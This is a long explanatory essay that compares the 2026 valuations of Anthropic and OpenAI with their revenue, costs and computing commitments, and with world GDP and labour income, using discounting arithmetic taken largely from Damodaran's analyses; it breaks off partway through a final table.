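# Can AI revenues justify AI company valuations? The sums compared with world output and labour income

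## Company values, sales, GDP and wages: what is being compared

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earn their money mainly by charging people and businesses to use trained AI models. Their sales have grown very quickly but are still small compared with the value investors put on each company, which is more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). OpenAI's rate was about $50 billion a year at the end of September (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

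That gap alone doesn't show that investors are mistaken. Buyers of shares pay for decades of future profit, and a company whose quarterly sales have grown twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's have, should be priced at many times its current sales. But the gap is wide enough to raise the questions of how large sales would have to become and whether the world economy has room for them. The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year and pays out roughly half of that for human work. Answering these questions requires comparing share prices, sales, output and wages, which are different kinds of quantities.

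### Sales, profit and present value

*Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests. Developers usually pay for it by how much text the model reads and writes, while office workers and private users mostly pay a monthly subscription. Metered use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to the investor site InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*. *Inference revenue* covers both kinds of payment, as well as payments for products built on the models.

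Revenue is total sales before costs are deducted. Recognised revenue is what a company has recorded in its accounts for a past period, while run-rate revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. The two can differ widely for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to its prospectus (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but its run-rate revenue at the end of that year was roughly $9 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). The run-rate is the better guide to the size of the business that December, provided that customers kept spending at December's pace.

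Profit is the revenue left after costs. A company with $100 of revenue and $70 of running costs has an operating margin of 30%, and tax then reduces its profit further. Shareholders have a claim on profit, not revenue, so two companies with the same sales can be worth very different amounts.

Most of the profit that investors hope for from AI lies years ahead, and they value a distant dollar below one in hand, because they could have earned a return on the money elsewhere and because the distant dollar may never arrive. The yearly return they require is the cost of capital, and they use it to convert future money into a *present value*. At a cost of capital of 10%:

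- $110 due in one year is worth $110 ÷ 1.10 = $100 today.
- $110 due in ten years is worth $110 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ = about $42 today.

The present value of a company is the sum of such terms, one for each future year's profit. If the profit were the same every year for ever, the sum would equal annual profit divided by the cost of capital. A profit of $10 a year would be worth $100 at a cost of capital of 10%, and $125 at 8%. A fall of two percentage points in the return that investors demand can therefore raise a valuation by a quarter without any increase in sales.

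### A one-off price against a yearly flow

A valuation is the price of an entire company on a given date, while GDP and labour income are amounts per year. Economists call the first a stock and the second a flow, and a ratio of one to the other is easy to misread. A house may cost five times its owner's annual salary, but the owner does not spend five times that salary on it every year. Similarly, a $2 trillion company has a valuation equal to 1.7% of a year's world GDP, but it does not take in 1.7% of world GDP each year.

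Comparing a company's valuation with GDP or wages requires converting it into a yearly amount. At a 10% cost of capital, a steady profit of $200 billion a year that starts next year and never ends has a present value of $2 trillion. That profit is about 0.17% of world GDP. The revenue needed to produce it would have to be several times larger, because most of a company's revenue goes on costs, and larger still if the profits start later.

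A valuation applies the latest share price to every share, traded or not, so it can far exceed the amount investors have paid. Anthropic's stock-market listing and a private share sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion at $83 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion for the whole company, but most of the shares did not change hands. Valuations are also more volatile than output or wages. In the seven days to 1 December, Anthropic's share price rose from roughly $82 to more than $110. Across its 13.4 billion issued shares, that was a gain of over $370 billion, more than four years of sales at October's rate.

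### What investors pay for the companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at just over $97, as Stan's article records. Within days they had dropped below the offer price of $83, but by 3 December they had climbed to a record of around $120. For that day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives the company a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, while Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion. Their share prices differ by less than two dollars, so nearly all of the $600 billion gap comes from the number of shares counted. Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) points out that the same thing happened in November, when headlines based on one filing with one price range gave values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion.

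The first three counts below come from InTickers. The last is ABC Bourse's valuation divided by its share price, and using the top of November's price range gives the same result.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $120 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Class A (voting) shares only | 7.73 billion | $0.93 trillion |
| All issued shares, less those that Anthropic's own subsidiary holds | 12.52 billion | $1.50 trillion |
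| All issued shares | 13.37 billion | $1.60 trillion |
| All issued shares plus options and restricted shares | about 18 billion | about $2.2 trillion |

The Class A count is too low for this purpose because it leaves out the Class N shares, which make up about two fifths of the ownership. Business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which have no vote but carry the same rights in other respects except conversion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares next to a market value of $1.27 trillion, but multiplying the listed shares by the $96 price gives $0.73 trillion. The subsidiary's shares matter less, and accountants leave them out because a company cannot owe part of its profits to itself.

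The large difference between the share counts comes from options and restricted shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted share becomes the holder's own only once a condition is met, typically a period of employment. Holders will have a claim on future profits once they have their shares, so the widest count is the fairest for working out how much profit would justify the price. It overstates the value a little, because option holders must still pay for their shares and some restricted shares will lapse. Anthropic's value in early December is thus about $1.6 trillion on issued shares and somewhat under $2.2 trillion on all potential ones.

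OpenAI has no daily share price, so its $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a private funding round. Investors had paid in $11 billion by 6 November, with perhaps $9 billion to follow. A handful of buyers negotiate such a price, and they usually receive preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack. When they do, applying their price to every share overstates the company's total value. Private valuations also normally include potential shares, so OpenAI's $1.25 trillion should be compared with Anthropic's higher figure.

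Two other companies often appear in the same comparisons. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that now owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI models run on. The venture investor Tunguz put its market value at $4.8 trillion, or 22 times its yearly revenue of $215 billion.

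| Company | Valuation | Date | Kind of price | What it mainly sells | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1.6 trillion (issued shares); nearly $2.2 trillion (all potential shares) | 3 December 2026 | Stock market | Use of AI models | InTickers; ABC Bourse |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 6 November 2026 | Private round, as reported | Use of AI models | Deutscher |
| SpaceX with xAI | $1.765 trillion | 12 June 2026 | Offer price at listing | Launches, satellite internet, AI | AllMind |
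| Nvidia | $4.8 trillion | Undated, no later than August 2026 | Stock market | Chips | Tunguz |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI depend primarily on selling models. Part of SpaceX's price is for rockets and satellite internet, which would have value even without AI revenue. Nvidia depends on other companies' spending on AI data centres, which can run ahead of inference revenue for years before that revenue has to justify it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large AI businesses inside much larger companies, so a shortfall in AI sales would hurt them but would not determine the value of the whole company.

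Another reason not to add the valuations together is that some of these companies own stakes in each other. According to AllMind's timeline, for example, Amazon marked up its holding of Anthropic's preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a rise in Anthropic's value can also be counted in Amazon's.

### Revenue against value added

Adding up sales across companies can count the same money twice. Suppose households pay a model company $100 for a year of inference. The model company pays $60 of that to a cloud firm for computing power, and the cloud firm spends $30 on new chips. The three sellers report revenues of $100, $60 and $30, for an AI industry total of $190. This total includes the $60 of computing twice, once as the cloud firm's sales and once in the price households paid.

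National statisticians avoid this by counting *value added*, which is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms and uses up in production. The model company adds $40, and the cloud firm adds $60 if it buys nothing that it uses up within the year. Chips last for several years, so statisticians treat them as investment and do not subtract their price from the cloud firm's value added. The chip maker adds another $30 if it buys nothing from other firms. The total contribution to world GDP is therefore $130, made up of $100 of inference and $30 of new equipment. This is why a boom in data-centre building can lift GDP before customers have paid much for inference. Investors still need customers' payments to cover the cost of the chips over their life, and the $100 is the only money in the example that comes from outside the industry.

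The actual flows of money are more complicated than this. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) observes that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Anthropic also has a reported contract to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, disclosed in SpaceX's filing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Over a full year, that is a $15 billion cost for Anthropic and $15 billion of revenue for SpaceX, and much of the money may have come from the subscriptions and usage fees of Anthropic's customers.

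Even the revenues of two model companies are not exactly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*. If the cut were 20%, a $100 sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but $80 to OpenAI's.

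Many AI customers are businesses that buy AI as an input, and GDP counts value added, not total sales. If a law firm stops paying a freelance researcher $100 and pays a model company $100 for the same work, AI revenue rises by $100, the researcher's income falls by $100, and GDP does not change. Some or all of a trillion dollars in AI sales could therefore come from what firms now pay to people or other suppliers, so world output would not have to rise by a trillion dollars.

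### World output and the pay for human work

World GDP is about $120 trillion a year and US GDP about $32.5 trillion. Both figures appear in Nolan's article, the second in a quotation from the newsletter editor Fred Hickey. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated world output for 2025 at about $117 trillion, which is close to the article's figure. These totals convert other currencies into dollars at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives a world total above $200 trillion. The adjusted total is useful for comparing living standards but not for this comparison, because market rates determine how many dollars an AI company gets from its foreign customers.

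The US Bureau of Economic Analysis counts employee compensation as wages and salaries plus employers' contributions to pensions, health insurance and social insurance. In 2024 it came to about $15 trillion, a little over 51% of GDP. At the same share, employee compensation would be about $16.7 trillion if GDP were $32.5 trillion, though this is an extrapolation and not an official figure.

Employee compensation leaves out the income of self-employed people. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for hours worked and partly a return on the shop and its stock, and no record separates the two. Statisticians therefore estimate the split, and the result depends on their method. In an economy that produces $100, for example, 80 employees might earn $50 in total, 20 self-employed people $15, and owners of companies and property $35.

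- Assume that the self-employed earn the same average wage as employees. Their labour income is then 20 × $0.625 = $12.50, and the labour share, meaning labour income as a percentage of GDP, is 62.5%.
- Assume instead that their income divides between work and capital as it does in the rest of the economy, where employees get $50 of every $85. Their labour income is then about $8.80, and the labour share is 58.8%.

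The first assumption works fairly well in rich countries, but it is very inaccurate where most of the self-employed are small farmers and street traders, who earn much less than people with formal jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, therefore uses household and labour-force surveys to estimate how employees' pay varies with traits such as education, age, occupation and industry. It then uses that pattern to estimate what self-employed people with similar traits would earn for their labour. For countries without adequate surveys, it uses data from similar countries.

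On this basis the ILO put the world's labour share at 52.4% in 2024. With world output at $120 trillion, labour income is about $63 trillion a year for all kinds of work. This total is uncertain because nearly half of the world's workers are self-employed. An error of three percentage points in the share, which is less than the gap between the two methods above, would change the total by $3.6 trillion, more than forty times Anthropic's yearly sales at October's rate.

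## What AI companies' accounts show about revenue and cost

Anthropic's accounts are the fullest public record of what it costs to sell AI models, because companies that list their shares in the United States must publish results through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, contained results up to the end of June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November added the third quarter, and that the 2026 figures are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and much less is known about its costs.

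### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. First-quarter revenue was slightly more than in all of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The table below compares revenue with costs and results, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. A few, including all the first-quarter costs and results, are calculated from published totals and ratios.

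| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | about −0.6 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |

The operating result is revenue minus running costs. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. It made an operating loss in the third quarter because running costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The amended filing attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

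Only part of that $5.0 billion was avoidable. In the wording that Rijo quotes, it is the full cost of the short-term computing, and the same computing would still have cost something under a multi-year contract. If long contracts were a third cheaper, for example, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, calls the $5.0 billion a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off.

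Anthropic prefers to quote an adjusted operating margin, which excludes donation charges and share-based pay and was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. There is a reasonable case for excluding the donation charges, which have little to do with the cost of selling AI. The case for excluding share-based pay is weaker. It uses no cash, but it gives employees part of the company that would otherwise belong to the existing owners, and Anthropic will have to keep granting shares to keep its staff. The higher valuation of Anthropic counts all potential shares, which covers past grants but not future ones. Removing only the donation charges gives a third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, which is probably the fairest single figure for that quarter.

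These recognised sales also provide a check on the run-rate figures in the press. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* warns that run-rate revenue is not a standard accounting measure and that companies define it differently. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which agrees fairly well with Sacra's run-rate figures of $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. The run-rates also suggest that growth slowed further, to about 23% between July and October.

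### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose investors lend a company $10 million on notes that they can exchange for 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $5 billion, the 1% is worth $50 million. The notes still count as debt, and if the company records them at their current value, its debt goes up by $40 million and it reports a $40 million loss, even though it has not paid that money to anyone. Once the investors exchange their notes, the debt disappears and they own 1% of the company.

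Existing shareholders are diluted, since they now own 99% of the company instead of all of it. But a valuation that counts every potential share already includes that dilution, and deducting the accounting loss as well would count it twice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes a similar point about the net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, because the notes rose in value with the company and were already effectively shares. The same kind of charge distorted the 2025 accounts. It made up $34 billion of that year's $42 billion net loss, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

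In cash terms, however, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they paid out in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Customers' payments were therefore covering day-to-day cash expenses, though this measure somewhat overstates the company's financial strength because it excludes share-based pay and equipment spending.

### The cost of answering requests and the cost of training

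Anthropic's computing costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. These costs covered training and research as well as answering customers' requests. Sacra cautions that the combined figure does not establish a *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.

The figures allow a rough lower bound on what Anthropic earned from answering requests. If it had used all its computing for that purpose, each dollar of sales would have left 42 cents after computing costs. The figure would have been 71 cents if half the computing had gone to training and research. Support staff and cloud marketplace fees would reduce both amounts. Anthropic was therefore almost certainly making money on the average request, even in a quarter when it made an operating loss.

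A simplified example shows how the two can go together. A company spends $10 million training model A in the spring. In the summer customers pay $30 million to use it, and answering their requests costs $12 million. Model A has then earned $8 million over its life, even after paying for its own training. But during the summer the company also trains model B, which costs $25 million. Its summer accounts show:

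$30 million − $12 million − $25 million = −$7 million

The company can keep reporting losses like this even if every model earns back its cost, as long as each new model costs much more than the last. It could stop training and make $18 million a season from model A for as long as customers still wanted that model.

Customers might not want an existing AI model for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Some of those customers would presumably have stayed with an older Claude model if Anthropic had not released a newer one. But rivals release new models too, and a company that stopped training would soon be selling an inferior product. Training therefore looks more like a regular running cost than a one-off investment, and investors can't treat the profit on each request as profit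 they will eventually receive. The valuation depends on whether revenue can grow faster than the cost of staying competitive.

### Customers and computing commitments

No customer accounted for more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together accounted for about a quarter, and their share was down to 21% by the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue in that period. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Customers who had been buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, a net revenue retention rate of about 900%.

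But few of these customers have promised to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its sales in the third quarter. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that the company's own obligations are far larger and last much longer. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. The November amendment listed $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google and Broadcom account for almost a third, according to Deutscher, and the deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion.

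The total covers almost two decades, so it should not be compared directly with one year's sales. Sacra gives the timing:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027.
- About $378 billion more falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year.
- Nearly all of the remaining $448 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, the first of these amounts would correspond to annual revenue of about $120 billion, and the second to about $200 billion. The first revenue figure is about 50% above October's run-rate, which seems well within reach for a company that grew by 47% in a single quarter. The second is about two and a half times October's rate. These figures are not forecasts, and they are rough because some commitments are for equipment whose cost the accounts will spread over several years. Williams similarly concludes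 that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending.

### OpenAI's revenue and spending

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as "reported, not filed" because OpenAI has not published them. The net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

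Anthropic spent about $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost the same amount as OpenAI, but on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.04 for Anthropic. The periods differ, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic has the better business. In the same months of 2025, Anthropic's computing alone cost 1.7 times its revenue. OpenAI's costs may also have fallen relative to its revenue in 2026, but there are no comparable accounts to show it.

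Only scattered revenue figures are available for 2026. Augment puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion, equivalent to $23 billion a year. Press reports then gave a run-rate of "over $40 billion" in July and "nearly $70 billion" in late September, but Deutscher's report on OpenAI's November funding round gave about $50 billion for the end of September.

The July figure fits well with $50 billion, which implies growth of roughly a quarter over the summer, but not with nearly $70 billion, which would require growth of up to three quarters in the same few weeks. OpenAI can't have had both run-rates at the end of September unless the two reports measured different things. The higher figure might include Microsoft's part of shared sales, or contracts that had not yet produced revenue. It is also close to four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so someone may have confused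 the two companies. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, and the figures can't be reconciled. The estimates below use $50 billion.

### Sales through cloud partners

Part of the gap between Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's comes from how they count sales through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment, which is called *gross* booking, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which is called *net* booking. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that controls the service is the seller and books gross, while one that only arranges someone else's sale books its fee.

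The choice changes revenue and margins but not profit. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the model company has $60 of other costs:

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Costs | $80 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Operating margin | 20% | 25% |

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) argues that gross booking inflates Anthropic's headline figures relative to companies that book net. This is true, but the effect is probably small. Cloud marketplaces handle somewhat over 40% of Anthropic's revenue. If they kept 20% of each sale, net booking would lower its revenue by about 8%, reducing October's run-rate from $81 billion to roughly $74 billion. Even if they kept 30%, the run-rate would be about $71 billion, well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

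Gross booking is the more useful method for comparisons with world output or wages, because it records what customers pay. OpenAI's net figure leaves out money that its customers have spent on AI.

### Revenue of the whole industry

An estimate of the whole industry's revenue should count each customer's payment once. It should therefore leave out what model companies pay for chips and computing, and what firms that build products on other companies' models pay for those models. Spellbook, for example, sells contract-review software to lawyers and pays OpenAI for models, according to Sacra. If a law firm pays Spellbook $100 and Spellbook pays OpenAI $30 of it, the industry has earned $100 from outside, not $130.

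Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to a run-rate of about $131 billion in early autumn 2026. Three things are missing from this sum:

- Microsoft's part of the sales that OpenAI books net.
- Whatever firms like Spellbook charge beyond what they pay for models.
- The AI sales of every other model seller, including Google, xAI and the Chinese developers.

The last item is the largest and the hardest to estimate, partly because Google and Microsoft often sell AI as part of wider software subscriptions. If the missing items added 25% to 75% to the sum, the industry's run-rate would be about $165 billion to $230 billion. This range is based more on judgement than on data.

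According to commentators, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, has claimed that AI revenue is under $250 billion. On the measure used here, the claim would be wrong only if the missing items exceeded $119 billion, or about nine tenths of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales, which is possible but doesn't seem likely. The claim is even more likely to hold for recognised revenue. Anthropic will recognise about $54 billion in 2026 if it keeps up October's pace to the end of the year. OpenAI's total would be about $37 billion if its sales grew steadily between the reported figures and then stayed at September's level. The combined total would be about $91 billion.

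Much higher totals usually include suppliers' revenue. For example, adding Nvidia's yearly revenue to the two model companies' sales gives $346 billion but counts some of the money twice.

Even $250 billion would be only about 0.2% of world output and 0.4% of world labour income, but that figure may soon be out of date. If Anthropic and OpenAI both grew at the 23% a quarter estimated from Anthropic's recent run-rates, they would add about $30 billion to their combined annualised revenue in one quarter.

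### Whether growth and margins will last

Accounts record past sales, but nearly all of the value investors see in these companies depends on future sales. Azhar says Anthropic's filing does not settle whether the company can keep growing fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Williams considers the third-quarter slowdown the biggest uncertainty about the company's finances.

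Mowshowitz offers several possible reasons for the slowdown. Customers disliked some of that year's Claude models, OpenAI's competing model was impressive, and business use may dip in the summer. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. A summer dip would reverse by itself, and a poor run of models might end with the next release. But if large customers switch whenever a rival moves ahead, sales will stay unpredictable and Anthropic will have to keep spending heavily on training.

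Anthropic could survive for years without sales growth. Suppose its sales stayed at $81 billion a year, its computing costs rose in line with its commitments, and its other running costs, excluding donations, stayed at the third quarter's pace of about $23 billion a year. It would then lose around $58 billion a year from late 2027. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The 801 million new shares it offered in its November listing came to about $67 billion at $83 each, and it sold more shares privately. On these rough assumptions, the money would last until about the end of 2030, even without the private sale. This is much less reassuring for shareholders, who would own a company with large yearly losses and about $448 billion of commitments still to come.

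## How much revenue the valuations require

At its present sales, Anthropic would eventually lose tens of billions of dollars a year, so a valuation in the trillions makes sense only if sales become much larger. The revenue required depends on how long the growth takes, what return investors want while they wait, how much of each dollar of sales the company keeps as profit, and how much investors will pay for each dollar of that profit once growth has slowed. With those four inputs, the required revenue can be calculated in a few lines. Analysts who reach very different answers have mostly used similar methods with different inputs.

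### Working back from a price to a revenue

Suppose investors pay $2 trillion for a company that will pay them nothing for ten years. At a cost of capital of 10%, it must be worth this much by the tenth year:

$2 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = about $5.19 trillion

By then its fast growth is over, and buyers value it at some multiple of its yearly profit. If they pay 14.4 times profit, the company needs a profit of $5.19 trillion ÷ 14.4, or $360 billion. If it keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales after running costs and tax, it needs revenue of $360 billion ÷ 0.30, or $1.2 trillion. The general formula for this break-even revenue is:

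revenue in year T = valuation × (1 + cost of capital)ᵀ ÷ (profit multiple × after-tax margin)

In August 2026, when Anthropic was rumoured to be listing at $2 trillion, Damodaran's slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) put the revenue needed to justify that price at close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The extra five years raise the requirement by about 60%, because the investors' $2 trillion must grow to $8.35 trillion over fifteen years.

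The formula assumes that investors receive their whole return at the end. Profits paid out earlier would lower the required revenue, and so would cash the company already holds. Anthropic held $132 billion at the end of September, before the listing. Selling new shares would raise the required revenue. If Anthropic sold another tenth of itself to pay for computing, its existing shareholders would own 90% of the future company, and revenue would have to be about 11% higher to give them the same return.

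### What a multiple of 14 assumes

Working backwards from Damodaran's figures gives the multiple of 14.4. Roger Montgomery's *A value investor’s framework for AI*, a post on a fund manager's blog, does the same calculation and gets about 14.5.

A multiple of this kind is a forecast of growth after year T. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit grows at a constant rate for ever, its value is next year's profit divided by the gap between the cost of capital and the growth rate. As a multiple of this year's profit, that is:

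profit multiple = (1 + growth) ÷ (cost of capital − growth)

At a 10% cost of capital, a multiple of 14.4 fits a company that grows about 2.9% a year without reinvesting any of its profit. Few companies can do that, but the same multiple fits one that reinvests a sixth of its profit and grows 4% a year. Either would be a mature business, growing more slowly than the world economy has usually grown in money terms. Damodaran's calculation therefore assumes that the boom will be over by 2036.

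A multiple of 14.4 on a 30% margin is 4.3 times revenue, and investors currently pay much more than that for large technology companies. Alphabet traded at 8.36 times revenue and Meta at 6.66 times on 26 October, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If buyers in 2036 valued Anthropic as they now value those two companies, a $2 trillion price would require revenue of only about $620 billion to $780 billion. This is the best technical argument for a lower figure, but it is partly circular, because Alphabet's current price includes investors' hopes for its own AI business, and the calculation is meant to test those hopes.

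### Anthropic's price in December 2026

On Damodaran's assumptions, each dollar of valuation requires about 60 cents of annual revenue in ten years. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, counting options and restricted shares, so each $10 increase in its share price adds about $180 billion to its valuation and about $108 billion to the revenue it needs in 2036.

Investors in the November listing paid $83 a share, and justifying that price would take about $900 billion of revenue in 2036. The first trade on the Nasdaq was at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which raised the revenue needed to $1.2 trillion. At the 3 December price of $120, it is about $1.3 trillion. The share price is not a precise prediction of revenue, because nobody learned anything on the morning of 19 November that could have raised a sensible forecast for 2036 by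 $300 billion.

A later report, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), gives a lower closing price of $91.88 for Friday 4 December, after a gain of 11% that day. That would mean a price of about $83 on the Thursday, when two other outlets reported about $120. The article may have used old data, since its figures fit the previous Friday much better. At $91.88, the required revenue would be about $1 trillion.

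The table shows how the required revenue changes with the inputs, starting from a valuation of $2.2 trillion. Growth after year T is 2.9% in every case, so the profit multiple falls as the cost of capital rises.

| After-tax margin | Cost of capital | Profit multiple | Revenue needed after 10 years | Revenue needed after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 20.0 | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
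| 30% | 10% | 14.4 | $1.3 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 30% | 12% | 11.3 | $2.0 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| 20% | 8% | 20.0 | $1.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20% | 10% | 14.4 | $2.0 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 20% | 12% | 11.3 | $3.0 trillion | $5.4 trillion |

Over ten years, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 12% increases the required revenue about as much as cutting the margin from 30% to 20%. Every figure would be about 27% lower if the company were valued on issued shares alone, at $1.6 trillion. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation requires about $750 billion of revenue in ten years under Damodaran's assumptions.

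A 30% margin after tax is demanding. If tax takes a quarter of profit, it requires an operating margin of 40%, while Anthropic's was 8% in the third quarter of 2026, excluding donation charges. But Nvidia exceeded a 30% net margin in its last financial year, making a net profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, or 56%, according to Fortune (2026).

Damodaran himself was less generous once he had Anthropic's prospectus. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) weighs the falling ratio of computing costs to revenue against several risks: customers might cut AI spending in a recession, their loyalty is untested, and the computing commitments expose the company to default. The Chinese financial site 金融界 gives the results of that October valuation in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Damodaran expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and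 a worst case of $200 billion. He assumed an operating margin of 27.5%, or roughly 21% after tax, and a cost of capital of 9.74%, which gave a fair value of $1.48 trillion.

The simple formula needs a profit multiple of about 18, rather than 14.4, to turn those inputs into $1.48 trillion. The difference probably comes from things the formula ignores, such as cash holdings and profits earned before 2036, and perhaps from a lower cost of capital once the company is mature. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the price, the early December price of $2.2 trillion would require about $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036. That price would therefore be justified only if the average outcome were close to Damodaran's best case.

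### The industry's requirement against world output and wages

Damodaran also made this calculation for all sellers of AI products combined. He put their value at $5 trillion, which he called probably conservative, and assumed a lower margin of 20%. The industry would then need revenue of $5 trillion after ten years or more than $8 trillion after fifteen.

These are round numbers. With a multiple of 14.4, the formula gives a required revenue of $4.5 trillion after ten years if the 20% profit margin is after tax, and $6 trillion if a quarter of that profit goes in tax. The combined value looks low by December, because Anthropic and OpenAI alone account for about $3.4 trillion of it on the wider share count. That figure excludes xAI, the AI businesses of Google and Microsoft, and hundreds of smaller firms.

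If world GDP grows at 5% a year in money terms, it will rise from $120 trillion today to about $195 trillion in 2036 and $250 trillion in 2041. If labour keeps its present share of 52.4%, labour income will be about $102 trillion and $131 trillion in those years.

| Damodaran's August case | Revenue needed | Share of world GDP that year | Share of world labour income that year |
|---|---|---|---|
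| Anthropic at $2 trillion, in 2036 | $1.2 trillion | 0.6% | 1.2% |
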